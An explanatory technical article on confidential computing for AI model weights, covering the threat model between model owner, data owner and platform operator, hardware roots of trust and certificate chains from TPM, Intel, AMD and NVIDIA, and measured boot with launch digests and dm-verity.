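# Hardware roots of trust and key management for confidential computation of AI models

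## The parties, the threat and the basic terms

Confidential computing runs a program on a machine whose operator cannot read the program's data. Companies that build AI models have begun to use it to protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers the model learns in training, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Suppose a model owner sells its model to a bank, and the bank insists on running it in its own data centre because customer records may not leave the building. The owner ships the weights encrypted and wants them decrypted only inside an approved machine running approved software, so that they stay unreadable to the bank's administrators and on the bank's disks.

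The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a design for this case, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026. NVIDIA compares the arrangement with the two usual ones. Serving the model over the internet from the owner's data centre protects the weights, but the customer's data must leave its premises. If the owner hands over open weights instead, the data stay on the premises but the owner loses control of the model. NVIDIA's design aims to protect both the model and the data. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a draft standard for the same problem, which Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes. Under the draft, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves that it meets conditions the model's builder signed, and the builder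 can withdraw access later.

### Who wants what hidden from whom

The design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) distinguishes three parties. The model owner holds the rights to the weights and decides where they may be decrypted. The data owner supplies the prompts and receives the answers. The platform operator, which the paper calls the "service provider", runs the physical machines and their low-level software. The operator may be a cloud company or a customer's own IT department.

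The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and architecture from the data owner and the platform operator. The data owner wants to hide the inputs and outputs from the model owner and the operator. The operator has no secret in the computation, but it wants to assure the others that it cannot see theirs. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* points out that the operator also cannot assume that the code it hosts is harmless, since a tenant may try to break out into the host.

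One organisation can fill two of these roles. The bank is both data owner and platform operator, so it has an obvious use for a copy of the weights and also controls the server room. A model owner can also be its own platform operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights inaccessible to its own staff from the start of training.

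Each party still has to trust the others for something. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a chapter of the same 2026 design, spells this out:

| Party | What the design trusts it for | What the design keeps from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model owner | Defining the approved workload, protecting its own model | The customer's infrastructure, data stores and operational logs |
| Data owner | Deciding which data may enter and what the service may log | Plaintext weights, model keys, model internals |
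| Platform operator | Availability, correct launch, approved operation of the host | Plaintext weights, model keys, decrypted memory |

NVIDIA lists four further roles, of which the key-release authority has the most power over the weights. It keeps the list of approved software and enforces the rules about which machines get the key. The owner no longer has to trust the platform operator with the weights, but must trust whoever runs the key-release service.

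### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-384, a common choice in confidential computing, produces 48 bytes whether the input is a one-line script or a terabyte of weights. Changing one bit of the input produces a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Anyone who holds the right hash can therefore check a whole file against it. In this field, a measurement is a component's hash, which the machine records before the component runs.

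A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone can check it with the public key. If the check succeeds, someone with the private key signed exactly this message. The check does not establish that the message is true or that only the intended signer has the private key. Both limits also apply when a machine signs a statement about itself.

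The public key also needs to be authenticated, because an attacker could publish a key and claim that it belongs to a genuine chip. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder. In a certificate chain, the maker of a processor uses its root key to certify an intermediate key, which in turn certifies the key in one particular chip. Whoever checks the chip's signature follows the certificates up to the root key, which no further signature certifies and which the checker has decided in advance to trust. The hardware similarly has a root of trust, a component whose correct behaviour everyone has to assume because nothing beneath it can check it.

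### Encryption in use

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit protects data crossing a network, usually through TLS, the protocol behind secure web pages. Companies have had both for years, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, a report on Cohere, an AI company that says it can now keep its customers' prompts hidden even from itself. Neither protects data during computation, when the prompt and the model's weights sit in memory as plaintext (readable form).

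On a shared server, the hypervisor is the software best placed to read that memory. It divides one physical machine into several virtual machines and gives each a share of memory and processor time. Every virtual machine has its own operating system and behaves like a separate computer, but the hypervisor runs beneath them all with higher privileges. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), states that a lower layer can normally see and control everything in the layers above it. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can copy a model out of a running virtual machine without logging in to it.

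A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that reverses this order. The processor blocks the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading the area's memory or tampering with it, and switches off debugging tools that would expose its contents. The hardware can also produce attestation evidence, a signed statement identifying the hardware and the software it started, which someone on another machine can check. Allen and colleagues define a TEE by these two properties, isolation and remote attestation. A TEE can be as small as a single process, but for AI models it is more often a confidential VM, a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. Processors with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX technology support confidential VMs. The protection must also extend to the GPU, the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic.

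"Encryption in use" is a loose name for confidential computation. The processor encrypts what it writes to the memory chips, but its arithmetic units still work on plaintext, so isolation has to keep everyone else from accessing that plaintext.

### Why the weights have to be readable somewhere

A model computes mostly by multiplying and adding. A layer takes a list of inputs x and a table of weights w, and computes each output as a sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …. The processor needs the actual values to compute these sums, because ordinary encryption turns them into what look like random bits, and the result of arithmetic on those bits doesn't decrypt to anything useful.

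Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, so a server could in principle run a model without decrypting anything. Adding the encryptions of a and b gives an encryption of a + b, and multiplying them gives an encryption of a × b. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that the technique was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI inference needs. It has become much faster since then but is still far too slow.

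The recent systems use a scheme called CKKS, which computes approximately. The server can multiply an encrypted value only a limited number of times in a row before it has to refresh it, and refreshing takes a lot of computation. Polynomials have to approximate any step that is not a sum or product, such as the function that turns attention scores into proportions. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 366.4 seconds to process a prompt of 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) with an eight-billion-parameter model on one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU. The preprint still has a placeholder for the output quality of the encrypted run. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the time for a prompt of that length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption,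 the job takes about two trillion arithmetic operations, which one H100 can finish in well under a tenth of a second.

Those times cover only reading the prompt. For writing the answer, *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds per token on a model of the same size, so an answer of 500 tokens would take nearly fourteen hours. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

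Besides being slow, these systems encrypt the prompt but leave the model owner's weights in plaintext on the server. Fan and colleagues state outright that they do not protect the weights. This arrangement helps a bank that sends its data to the model owner, but not a model owner whose weights sit in the bank's data centre. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) describes a second setting, in which the weights are encrypted. But if the prompt is encrypted as well, every product of a weight and an input becomes a multiplication of two encrypted values, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) identifies as especially demanding to compute. In an ordinary single-key scheme, the answers would also be encrypted under the owner's key, so the bank would have to ask the owner to decrypt each one.

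Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute jointly without showing each other their inputs, is no faster. Allen and colleagues cite about five minutes per token for a seven-billion-parameter model. For a TEE with a confidential GPU, they give an overhead of under 7% on an eight-billion-parameter model and almost none on a larger one. NVIDIA's own benchmarks, in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, show up to 98% of normal performance, which is a vendor's best case but is consistent with a low overhead. However, a TEE's secrecy depends on a chip and the company that made it, rather than on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, as in homomorphic encryption.

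### What the attacker controls

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the host it runs on, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The attacker may be an intruder or an insider. Each party also treats the other two as attackers. The weights should stay secret even if the bank's administrators copy the encrypted files, alter network traffic and replace the hypervisor.

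The promised protection is more modest than that assumption suggests. The paper adopts the goal of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, which wants reading a TEE's contents to be "not an economically or logically viable attack during execution". This goal concerns how expensive an attack is, and it applies only while the program runs, so a careless backup of the plaintext weights could still expose them. The paper also requires the platform operator to guarantee that nobody has compromised the hardware's root of trust, for instance by leaking its private key. When the bank is the operator, the model owner needs that guarantee from someone else, starting with the chip maker, because the bank is the party the owner wants protection against.

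"Everything outside the TEE" also includes threats that the hardware cannot withstand. Allen and colleagues stress that today's server TEEs defend against software attacks, and that their designers gave up some resistance to physical attack for speed and larger memory.

NVIDIA is specific about where its own design stops. It covers an administrator of the host who tries to read the virtual machine's memory, a thief who looks for plaintext weights on the disk, and anyone who attaches ordinary debugging tools or searches the usual places where virtual machines store secrets. It does not cover the following:

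- A malicious guest image. The model owner supplies the software inside the confidential VM, and the hardware isolates bad software just as well as good.
- Vulnerable inference code. A bug in the program that serves the model may let an attacker run commands inside the TEE, next to the plaintext weights. An application that writes prompts to a log exposes them without any bug at all.
- A compromised attestation or key-release administrator. Someone who can edit the list of approved software can add their own program to it and receive the key in the ordinary way.
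- Side channels, through which an attacker infers secrets from timing, memory access patterns or power use.
- Physical attack on the machine.
- Denial of service. The platform operator can cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the virtual machine.

These gaps affect the two sides differently. A malicious guest image threatens the bank, which can protect itself by inspecting the software or having an auditor do so. Side channels and physical attacks mainly threaten the model owner, because the bank has the machine in its building and can work on it for as long as it wants. Denial of service matters little here, because the bank would mainly harm itself by switching off its own server.

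### From the chip to the key

Seven conditions must hold before the model owner can safely make the weights readable, and each depends on those before it. The chip proves its identity with a private key that its maker has certified. As the machine starts, it records a hash of each piece of firmware and software before running it. The processor and the GPU isolate the confidential VM's memory, which works only if the firmware in that boot record is sound. A verifier, a service that the model owner trusts, checks the signed evidence against expected values. Another hash identifies the model files, because approved software can still load the wrong weights. The key broker, the service that hands out keys, then releases the key to the machine. Finally, someone must be able to recover a lost key, but if they can give it to an unchecked machine, the earlier precautions don't protect the weights.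 Even a flawless key broker cannot make up for a chip whose signing key an attacker has extracted. Help Net Security notes of OPAQUE's standard that a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is where it belongs or has been stolen.

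## How a chip proves its identity

The model owner has never seen the bank's server and has to decide whether a signed message arriving over the network came from a genuine processor or a program imitating one. A program can copy anything a processor reveals, including its model name and serial number, so a chip's identity starts with a secret that never leaves the chip.

Manufacturers typically store the secret in fuses, which the factory can set once and nobody can change back. *Device Identifier Composition Engine*, Android's guide to the scheme its devices use, describes a random value that the factory puts into the chip and that the ROM code reads when the device starts. ROM is read-only memory built into the chip, so no software update can change the code in it. This code runs before anything an attacker could have replaced. It derives keys from the secret and then blocks access to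 the secret until the next reset, because any program that runs later might be malicious.

The secret alone can't prove the chip's identity to an outside party, so the manufacturer also issues an endorsement, which is a certificate for a public key that belongs to the chip.

### Measurement, storage and reporting

The usual division of a root of trust into three roles comes from the *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), published by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security component in most business PCs and many servers.

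The root of trust for measurement is the first code to run after a reset, usually on the main processor. It hashes the next piece of code and sends the hash to the root of trust for storage, memory that only the TPM can access. The root of trust for reporting signs the stored hashes so a remote party can check them.

Each role can fail without the signed message showing it. If the measuring code records the wrong hash, a sound TPM will sign a false record. If the storage fails, malware that starts later can overwrite the evidence that it arrived. If the reporting key leaks, an attacker can sign any record without having the machine. As the Trusted Computing Group notes, an outsider can still learn from certificates and expert evaluation how the manufacturer built a root of trust, but this is evidence of the component's design, not its current behavior.

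### DICE: a new secret for each layer of firmware

A TPM needs protected memory of its own, which many small components don't have. The Device Identifier Composition Engine, or DICE, gives them an identity with little more than a fused secret and a hash function. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out what happens after a reset:

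1. The boot code hashes the first firmware that is about to run.
2. It mixes this hash with the device secret, using a function that nobody can run backwards.
3. It locks the device secret and erases any traces of it from memory.
4. It starts the firmware and passes it the mixed value.

The standard lets the manufacturer combine the device secret with a hash of the firmware by computing either H(secret ‖ H(firmware)) or HMAC(secret, H(firmware)). H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. HMAC is a hash that takes a key, and it protects the device secret better than the plain hash.

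The same step can repeat for every later layer of software, which Google's *Open Profile for DICE* works out in detail. Each layer computes

next secret = KDF(current secret, hash of next firmware)

where KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way function whose output is suitable as a key. Write s₀ for the fused secret, f₁ for the first firmware and f₂ for the second. Then s₁ = KDF(s₀, H(f₁)) and s₂ = KDF(s₁, H(f₂)).

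If an attacker replaces f₁ with a modified version, f₁′, the boot code computes s₁′ = KDF(s₀, H(f₁′)) instead of s₁. The modified firmware would need s₁ to continue under the old identity, but it cannot compute s₁ without s₀, which the boot code has already locked. It cannot derive s₂ either, because even if it uses the correct hash of f₂, it gets KDF(s₁′, H(f₂)). If the attacker replaces only f₂, s₁ stays the same and the identity changes from the second layer onwards.

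An outside verifier cannot check these secrets directly, so the scheme also needs signatures. In Google's profile, the boot code derives one key pair from s₀ and another from s₁. It uses the private key from s₀ to sign a certificate for the public key from s₁, then destroys that private key before the firmware starts. The next layer does the same for the layer after it. The manufacturer certifies the public key from s₀, which connects the chain to a name the verifier knows.

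The attacker's modified firmware therefore receives a working key and a valid certificate. But the boot code signed the certificate before that firmware ran, and the certificate contains the hash of f₁′. A verifier that compares this hash with the reference value will reject the machine.

The inputs Google hashes into each secret include the code, the configuration, the authority whose signature the device requires on its firmware, and the operating mode, such as normal, debug or recovery. A machine that starts in debug mode therefore has a different identity even if its code is unchanged.

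A security patch changes the identity just as malware does, so a device that encrypted its files under s₁ would be locked out of them after a routine update. Google's profile offers a second secret for stored data, which does not depend on the code or configuration and so survives updates. Any firmware signed by the same authority can then decrypt the files, so the profile warns that this works well only on a machine that blocks unapproved code from starting.

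The DICE boot engine does not measure itself. Some manufacturers need to be able to update it, and the Trusted Computing Group states that such updates do not appear in the derived secret and "must be inherently trusted". Someone who can push a malicious update to the engine can therefore do so without changing the device's identity. Anyone who obtains a leaked layer secret can also impersonate the device.

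### Four chains of certificates

The TPM, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all connect a secret in the hardware to a manufacturer's certificate, but they treat firmware versions differently.

| Chain | Who certifies the device key | What the firmware version affects | How revocation works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TPM | Usually the TPM's maker | Not the endorsement key, which survives updates | Each issuer publishes its own list |
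| Intel | Intel | The certified key and its certificate | Revocation lists, plus a signed table of version statuses |
| AMD | AMD, on request | The certified key and its certificate | One list per product line |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA | The key that signs reports | An online query for each certificate |

#### The TPM's endorsement and attestation keys

Each TPM contains a random seed from which it derives its endorsement key. The TPM's maker typically certifies this key, and the certificate may record the maker's name and how thoroughly an evaluator tested the design. In the 2019 architecture, the key does not depend on the TPM's firmware version, so a TPM can present the same endorsement key before and after a vulnerability is patched.

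A TPM usually uses its endorsement key to decrypt rather than to sign, because the key is unique to that TPM and others could link together everything a user signed with it. The TPM signs with a separate attestation key, which it creates and a certificate authority then certifies. In the procedure the Trusted Computing Group describes, the authority checks that the new key is inside a TPM by encrypting a random challenge to the endorsement key and tying the challenge to the attestation key's identity. The TPM releases the decrypted challenge only if it has that attestation key loaded. The authority issues the certificate after it receives the correct answer.

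An attacker could also compose a false boot report and ask the TPM to sign it with an attestation key. To prevent this, the TPM starts every message it generates about itself with a fixed value, and it will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that starts with that value.

Another certificate, from the computer's maker, confirms which machine the TPM is part of. Without it, a genuine TPM could be reporting on a different computer from the one the verifier means to check. The TPM's maker, the computer's maker and the authority that certifies the attestation key can each revoke only the certificates they issued, so a careful verifier has to check for revocations from all three.

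The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists a newer version of the specification, from March 2026. Virtual machines in the cloud often have a virtual TPM, which is software. The security blog Unmitigated Risk points out that a virtual TPM is only as trustworthy as the software stack that hosts it.

#### Intel's provisioning certificate and quoting enclave

For TDX, Intel reuses the chain it built for SGX, an older technology that isolates a single program in an enclave. When a confidential VM requests evidence, the processor produces a report with a keyed checksum that only software on the same machine can check. The quoting enclave, a small program that Intel supplies, checks this report and signs it with an attestation key. A remote party can then verify the signed report, which Intel calls a quote.

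The quoting enclave generates the attestation key locally, so Intel cannot certify it in advance. Instead, another Intel enclave signs the attestation key with the provisioning certification key, for which Intel issues a certificate. A verifier traces the quote to the attestation key, then to that certificate, an intermediate certificate and Intel's root certificate.

The machine derives the provisioning key from a hardware secret and a set of security version numbers, and the certificate also records these numbers. Intel raises one when an update fixes a security problem, not with every release. The verifier looks up the combination of numbers in a table that Intel signs, which gives a status such as up to date, out of date or revoked.

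Intel can revoke the certificate of one machine or change the status of a firmware version across a processor family. Both measures work only if Intel acts in time. According to Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable SGX platforms still had trusted status in 2022, months after researchers disclosed the flaws. A model owner can set a stricter rule than Intel's table, but only if it knows that it needs one.

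#### AMD's versioned chip key

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes three levels of certificates. A root key for each product line certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the VCEK, the key that signs one chip's attestation reports. The root and intermediate certificates last 25 years, and the chip's certificate, called the leaf certificate, lasts seven. The IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that a leaf certificate covers one physical CPU combined with a particular set of AMD firmware.

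The version numbers in the certificate cover the boot loader, the other security firmware and the processor's microcode. According to *TCB Versioning*, a guide from the confidential computing vendor enclaive, the security processor on AMD's earlier confidential VMs reported its own version number. Vulnerable firmware could therefore report the number of a patched version. SEV-SNP derives the signing key from the version numbers and a secret fused into the chip, so firmware at version 7 should have no access to the key for version 8.

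According to enclaive's *AMD SEV PKI*, a chip can derive its VCEK for any firmware version up to the current one, which lets an owner move secrets forward after an update. A chain of hashes can allow this while preventing older firmware from computing newer keys. For example, if a single component's highest possible version is 255, the secret for version v can be a starting secret hashed 255 − v times. The secret for version 8 is then hashed 247 times, and the secret for version 7 is hashed 248 times. Firmware at version 8 can hash its secret once more to get the secret for version 7, but firmware at version 7 would have to reverse a hash to get the secret for version 8.

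This protection ends if an attacker obtains the starting secret, as the title of *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* announces for AMD's Milan processors.

A DICE identity depends on the exact firmware, so a verifier needs a reference value for every build it wants to accept. AMD's scheme uses version numbers, which have an order, so a verifier can require version 8 or later, for example. But the verifier then relies on AMD to assign the numbers properly, because two different builds with the same numbers produce the same key.

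AMD lets customers download certificates for firmware it has not released yet, so that they can upgrade without delay. A certificate with a high version number therefore does not show that any chip runs that version. Only a signature from the matching private key shows that a chip has reached the version.

AMD creates each certificate when someone requests it. The request contains only the chip's identifier and the version numbers, yet the response contains the correct public key. For a Milan chip, the permitted version numbers allow 128 × 128 × 128 × 256 combinations, or about 537 million possible keys. AMD is unlikely to have stored them all for every chip it sold. Its service more likely computes them from secret material, in which case it could also compute the private keys.

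AMD's certificate revocation lists can name an intermediate key but appear unable to single out one chip. AMD publishes one list per product line, in a standard format that identifies certificates by serial number, and every VCEK certificate has the serial number zero. A model owner who learns that someone has stolen or opened a particular processor would have to block it by the hardware identifier in its certificate.

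AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) defines an alternative that cloud providers can use. The VLEK is unique to a cloud provider and firmware version, and its certificate names the provider, whereas a VCEK certificate identifies the chip. This is enough for a customer who only wants to know that the machine belongs to a certain cloud. But a model owner cannot use the certificate to restrict model weights to particular machines, and an attacker with a stolen VLEK could impersonate any of the provider's machines of that product line and firmware version.

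#### NVIDIA's device certificate

NVIDIA gives each GPU a device identity key in its fuses. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the rest of the certificate chain by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100. The chain starts with NVIDIA's root certificate, followed by certificates for the GPU model, the provisioning authority and the individual device. The fifth certificate covers the attestation key, and the GPU signs it with its device identity key.

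The GPU derives the attestation key by mixing a fused secret with measurements of certain firmware, much as in DICE. The device identity key stays the same when the firmware changes, so a verifier can recognise the GPU after an update and still detect that its firmware has changed. The attestation report includes version identifiers for the driver and the GPU's startup firmware, which the verifier uses to fetch the measurements NVIDIA expects for those versions.

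Some of the certificates reach the verifier through NVIDIA's driver, which an attacker may have altered. The verifier therefore discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. It also checks with NVIDIA's online service that each certificate is still valid. This check can promptly exclude a single GPU, but if the bank's data centre has no internet connection, the verifier needs another way to get recent information about validity.

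### Open designs

Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two processors inside the GPU performs attestation. NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They argue that this does not affect security because both processors are within the trusted boundary, but their difficulty shows how little outsiders can check when a design is proprietary.

Caliptra and OpenTitan are open-source roots of trust whose circuit descriptions and boot code are published. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra as a block that a manufacturer builds into a larger chip such as a CPU or GPU. Google and the non-profit engineering company lowRISC launched OpenTitan, which began as a design for a separate security chip.

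Caliptra follows the DICE pattern. It derives a first identity from a secret that the factory puts into the fuses, and further keys from the firmware it starts. The chip's buyer can add random data to the fuses after delivery, and Caliptra derives a second identity from that data. An attacker who copied the factory secret could not compute this second identity. OpenTitan has its own hardware for deriving keys, which Google's profile accepts for the key derivation step in DICE.

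A researcher who has the source can check whether the boot code locks the device secret before it starts the firmware. They can also simulate switching on debugging. The Trusted Computing Group requires that any attempt to read the secret in that case fail or return an unrelated value. They can also compile the boot code themselves and compare its hash with the one the manufacturer publishes.

Publishing a chip's design makes errors in it easier to find, but does not show outsiders that the manufacturer made the chip in the rack from that design. The manufacturer also supplies the fuses, the source of random numbers and the wiring around the open block, and these parts may remain secret.

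### The manufacturer, the factory and the way to the rack

Every certificate chain ends at the manufacturer's signing key. Someone who steals AMD's intermediate key can certify a key generated on a laptop, and a verifier will accept the laptop as a genuine processor. Revocation helps only after AMD has noticed the theft. A government that can compel the manufacturer to sign can also have false keys certified.

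The provisioning line, where the chip gets its secret and certificate, is a second point of trust. Google's profile permits three ways of running it, and each leaves something exposed:

- The manufacturer generates the secret and certificate beforehand and loads them into the chip. The secret exists outside the chip for a time, so the manufacturer has to destroy every other copy.
- The chip derives the secret from its own random data and some that the factory adds. No complete copy exists elsewhere, but the factory needs a certificate authority on site, and whoever controls it can certify false devices.
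- The chip derives its secret in the same way, while the manufacturer stores only a hash of the public key and an online authority issues the certificate later. An attacker who can add a hash to that database can obtain a certificate for a device that does not exist.

A factory can also mistakenly leave a chip without a secret. In Google's profile, such a chip behaves as if its secret were all zeros, so anyone can imitate it. The factory has to test that the chip's derived values differ from those that zeros would produce.

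After that, the chip passes through distributors, server builders and freight companies before reaching the bank. Its certificate remains valid whatever anyone does to the hardware around it along the way. The model owner can record the processors' identifiers at delivery and accept no others, which at least prevents the bank from substituting a chip it bought elsewhere. The identifiers don't show the condition of the chip or the building it is in. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2025 attack that extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD machines using about $1,000 of equipment, and a signature made with a copied key passes every check in the chain.

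## How measured boot records the software that started

The bank's server may contain a genuine processor and still start a modified operating system that copies the weights to a disk. The model owner therefore needs a record of the software that started, as well as proof of the hardware.

In measured boot, each program records the hash of the next one and then starts it, whatever the hash is. A remote party can check the recorded hashes before handing over a key, but measured boot doesn't stop malware from running. Secure boot differs in that each program checks the signature on the next one and starts it only if a trusted key signed it.

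Many machines use both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot alone is of little use to the model owner, because the bank controls its server's settings and can turn it off or add its own signing key. Measured boot normally records those settings too.

### The extend rule

A TPM stores measurements in platform configuration registers, or PCRs. Software can't write a value of its choice into them. It can only extend them, using a rule set out in TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source firmware project:

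PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ H(component))

Each new value depends on the old one, so the final value depends on every component since the machine restarted.

Real hashes are too long to compute by hand, but a toy version with two-digit numbers works the same way. In this example, the firmware's measurement is 12, the boot loader's is 45, and that of the kernel, the core of the operating system, is 78. Instead of hashing, the toy version puts the register's old value in front of the new measurement to make a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder as the register's new value. The register starts at 00.

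1. The firmware gives 0012, which leaves 12.
2. The boot loader gives 1245 = 12 × 97 + 81, which leaves 81.
3. The kernel gives 8178 = 84 × 97 + 30, which leaves 30.

A changed boot loader, or the same components in a different order, leads to a different final value:

| Boot | After the first component | After the second | Final value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 45, 78 (approved) | 12 | 81 | 30 |
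| 12, 46, 78 (changed boot loader) | 12 | 82 | 33 |
| 12, 78, 45 (changed order) | 12 | 17 | 96 |

The modified boot loader can't remove its own measurement, because the firmware recorded that measurement before starting the loader. But with the toy rule, malware could extend the register once more with the number 28. Since 3328 leaves a remainder of 30, the register would show the approved value again. A real hash function makes finding such a number impractical.

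A TPM has several of these registers. Dasharo, an open-source firmware distribution, lists registers 0 to 7 as mainly for firmware and 8 to 15 as reserved for the operating system, following the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023).

### The event log

A final value of 33 instead of 30 shows that something changed, but not what. The firmware therefore also keeps an event log and adds an entry each time it extends a register, as the Linux kernel document *TPM Event Log* explains. The verifier receives this log together with the register values that the TPM signed.

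The verifier checks the log by repeating the calculation from the log's entries. Suppose the bank starts the modified boot loader, 46, and edits the log to show 45. Replaying the edited log gives 30, but the TPM signed 33, so the verifier rejects the log. The log can therefore be stored in ordinary memory, where anyone may alter it. If the replay matches the signed value, the verifier can judge each entry separately and accept, for example, any kernel on its list.

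The entries can be hard to interpret. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, a post from April 2026 on the blog Unmitigated Risk, points out that the hash doesn't cover an entry's type or description, so an attacker can relabel an entry without changing any register. A careful verifier therefore relies on the measurement instead of the label. For firmware, the entry often gives only a memory address and a size, and some manufacturers measure settings in undocumented formats.

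### Launch digests in confidential VMs

The hypervisor loads the virtual machines, so a confidential VM's measurement has to come from something the hypervisor can't influence. On AMD machines it comes from the secure processor, a small separate processor on the same chip.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how this works. The hypervisor hands over the virtual machine's initial memory page by page, and the secure processor updates a running hash, the launch digest, with each page. In simplified form,

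digest_new = SHA-384(digest_old ‖ SHA-384(page) ‖ address ‖ type ‖ permissions)

The digest follows the extend rule, but each step also records where the piece goes in memory. Otherwise, the hypervisor could load approved code at the wrong address, and the processor might start in the middle of a routine. The digest also covers the processor's initial state, including the address of the first instruction. The secure processor finalises the digest before the virtual machine runs and includes it in every later attestation report.

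Some pages contribute only their address and type to the digest. One holds secret keys that the secure processor generates at each launch, so if the digest covered its contents, no two launches would match. Another lists the processor's features, as reported by the hypervisor. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the secure processor checks this list against a policy instead of measuring it. The check helps only if the kernel uses the list throughout the boot, since the hypervisor could otherwise give the kernel false values at some stage.

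Intel TDX provides five measurement registers. One holds the measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory and doesn't change after launch. Software inside the virtual machine can extend the other four while it runs, much like the registers of a TPM, and a verifier needs an event log to interpret them. An AMD report has a single launch measurement, so software needs another place to record anything after launch.

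### From virtual firmware to the files on disk

*SoK* (2025), a study of confidential VMs in public clouds, warns that the basic SEV-SNP launch digest does not cover the operating system or the root file system, which holds its programs and settings. If the hypervisor loads only the virtual firmware into the initial memory, two machines with the same digest can start completely different operating systems.

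Measured direct boot closes this gap. The hypervisor puts the hashes of three further items into a page that the digest covers, and the virtual firmware checks each item against its hash before using it:

- the kernel
- the initial RAM disk, a small set of files that the kernel needs before it can open the main disk
- the kernel command line, a line of text with settings for the kernel

The *VMLAUNCHUPDATE Interface Specification* from QEMU, a widely used open-source hypervisor, describes another method, in which the customer supplies all these parts and the firmware as one package that determines the launch digest.

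The measurement has to include the kernel command line because it can change what an unmodified kernel does, such as which disk it uses. *Kettle* (2026), a design for building software inside a confidential VM, measures the command line because the host could otherwise change it unnoticed.

The disk itself is usually too large to load and hash at launch. Linux has a feature called dm-verity that protects it with a hash tree. For a disk of four blocks with hashes h₁ to h₄, the root hash is

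root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

When a program reads the third block, the kernel hashes it, combines the result with the stored h₄, combines that with the stored H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and compares the outcome with the root hash. It does not need to read the other three blocks. On a real disk with 4,096-byte blocks and 32-byte hashes, each block of the tree holds 128 hashes, so three levels cover 128³ blocks, or 8 GiB.

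If the root hash is on the command line, the launch digest indirectly covers every byte of the root file system. If a bank administrator changes one program on the disk, an error occurs as soon as the kernel reads the affected block. Substituting a different root hash would change the command line, and therefore the digest.

The disk must be read-only because the root hash is fixed. *SNPGuard* (2024), an open-source tool for SEV-SNP machines, copies the directories that need to change into the virtual machine's protected memory, where they last only until the machine shuts down. The hash tree doesn't keep the disk's contents secret, so the tool deletes the keys for remote login when it prepares the disk. An owner with secrets on the disk can instead encrypt it and add integrity protection, but the machine then needs a key before it can finish starting. The model's weights are normally stored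 outside this disk image and must be measured separately.

### Where the expected values come from

A measurement is useful only if the verifier knows what value to expect. For a confidential VM, the model owner can compute the expected launch digest on its own computer from the same files and launch settings that the bank will use. NVIDIA requires an approved launch configuration as well as a measured image, and tells implementers to withhold the key if the measurements don't match the reference values.

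The owner of a physical server depends on the manufacturer for the firmware's expected values. TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021) assumes that the verifier can compare the log and the registers with a manifest of these values. Standard formats for such manifests exist, but according to *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* most manufacturers don't publish the values. Instead, organisations typically start a machine they believe to be clean and record its measurements. If that machine already had malicious firmware, the malicious firmware's measurements are recorded as expected values.

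NVIDIA is a partial exception. Its *TPM Reference Measurements* says the company publishes values for each release of its systems' software and firmware, but only for registers whose values don't vary between machines.

### Reproducible builds and the alternatives

A correct reference value identifies an image but doesn't show what the image does. To find that out, someone has to read the source code and confirm that the image was built from it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a build under one party's control doesn't reassure the others. If the model owner builds the image, the bank can't rule out an added function that sends customers' prompts elsewhere. If the bank builds it, the owner has the same worry about the weights. An intruder in the build environment could also add such a function without either of them knowing.

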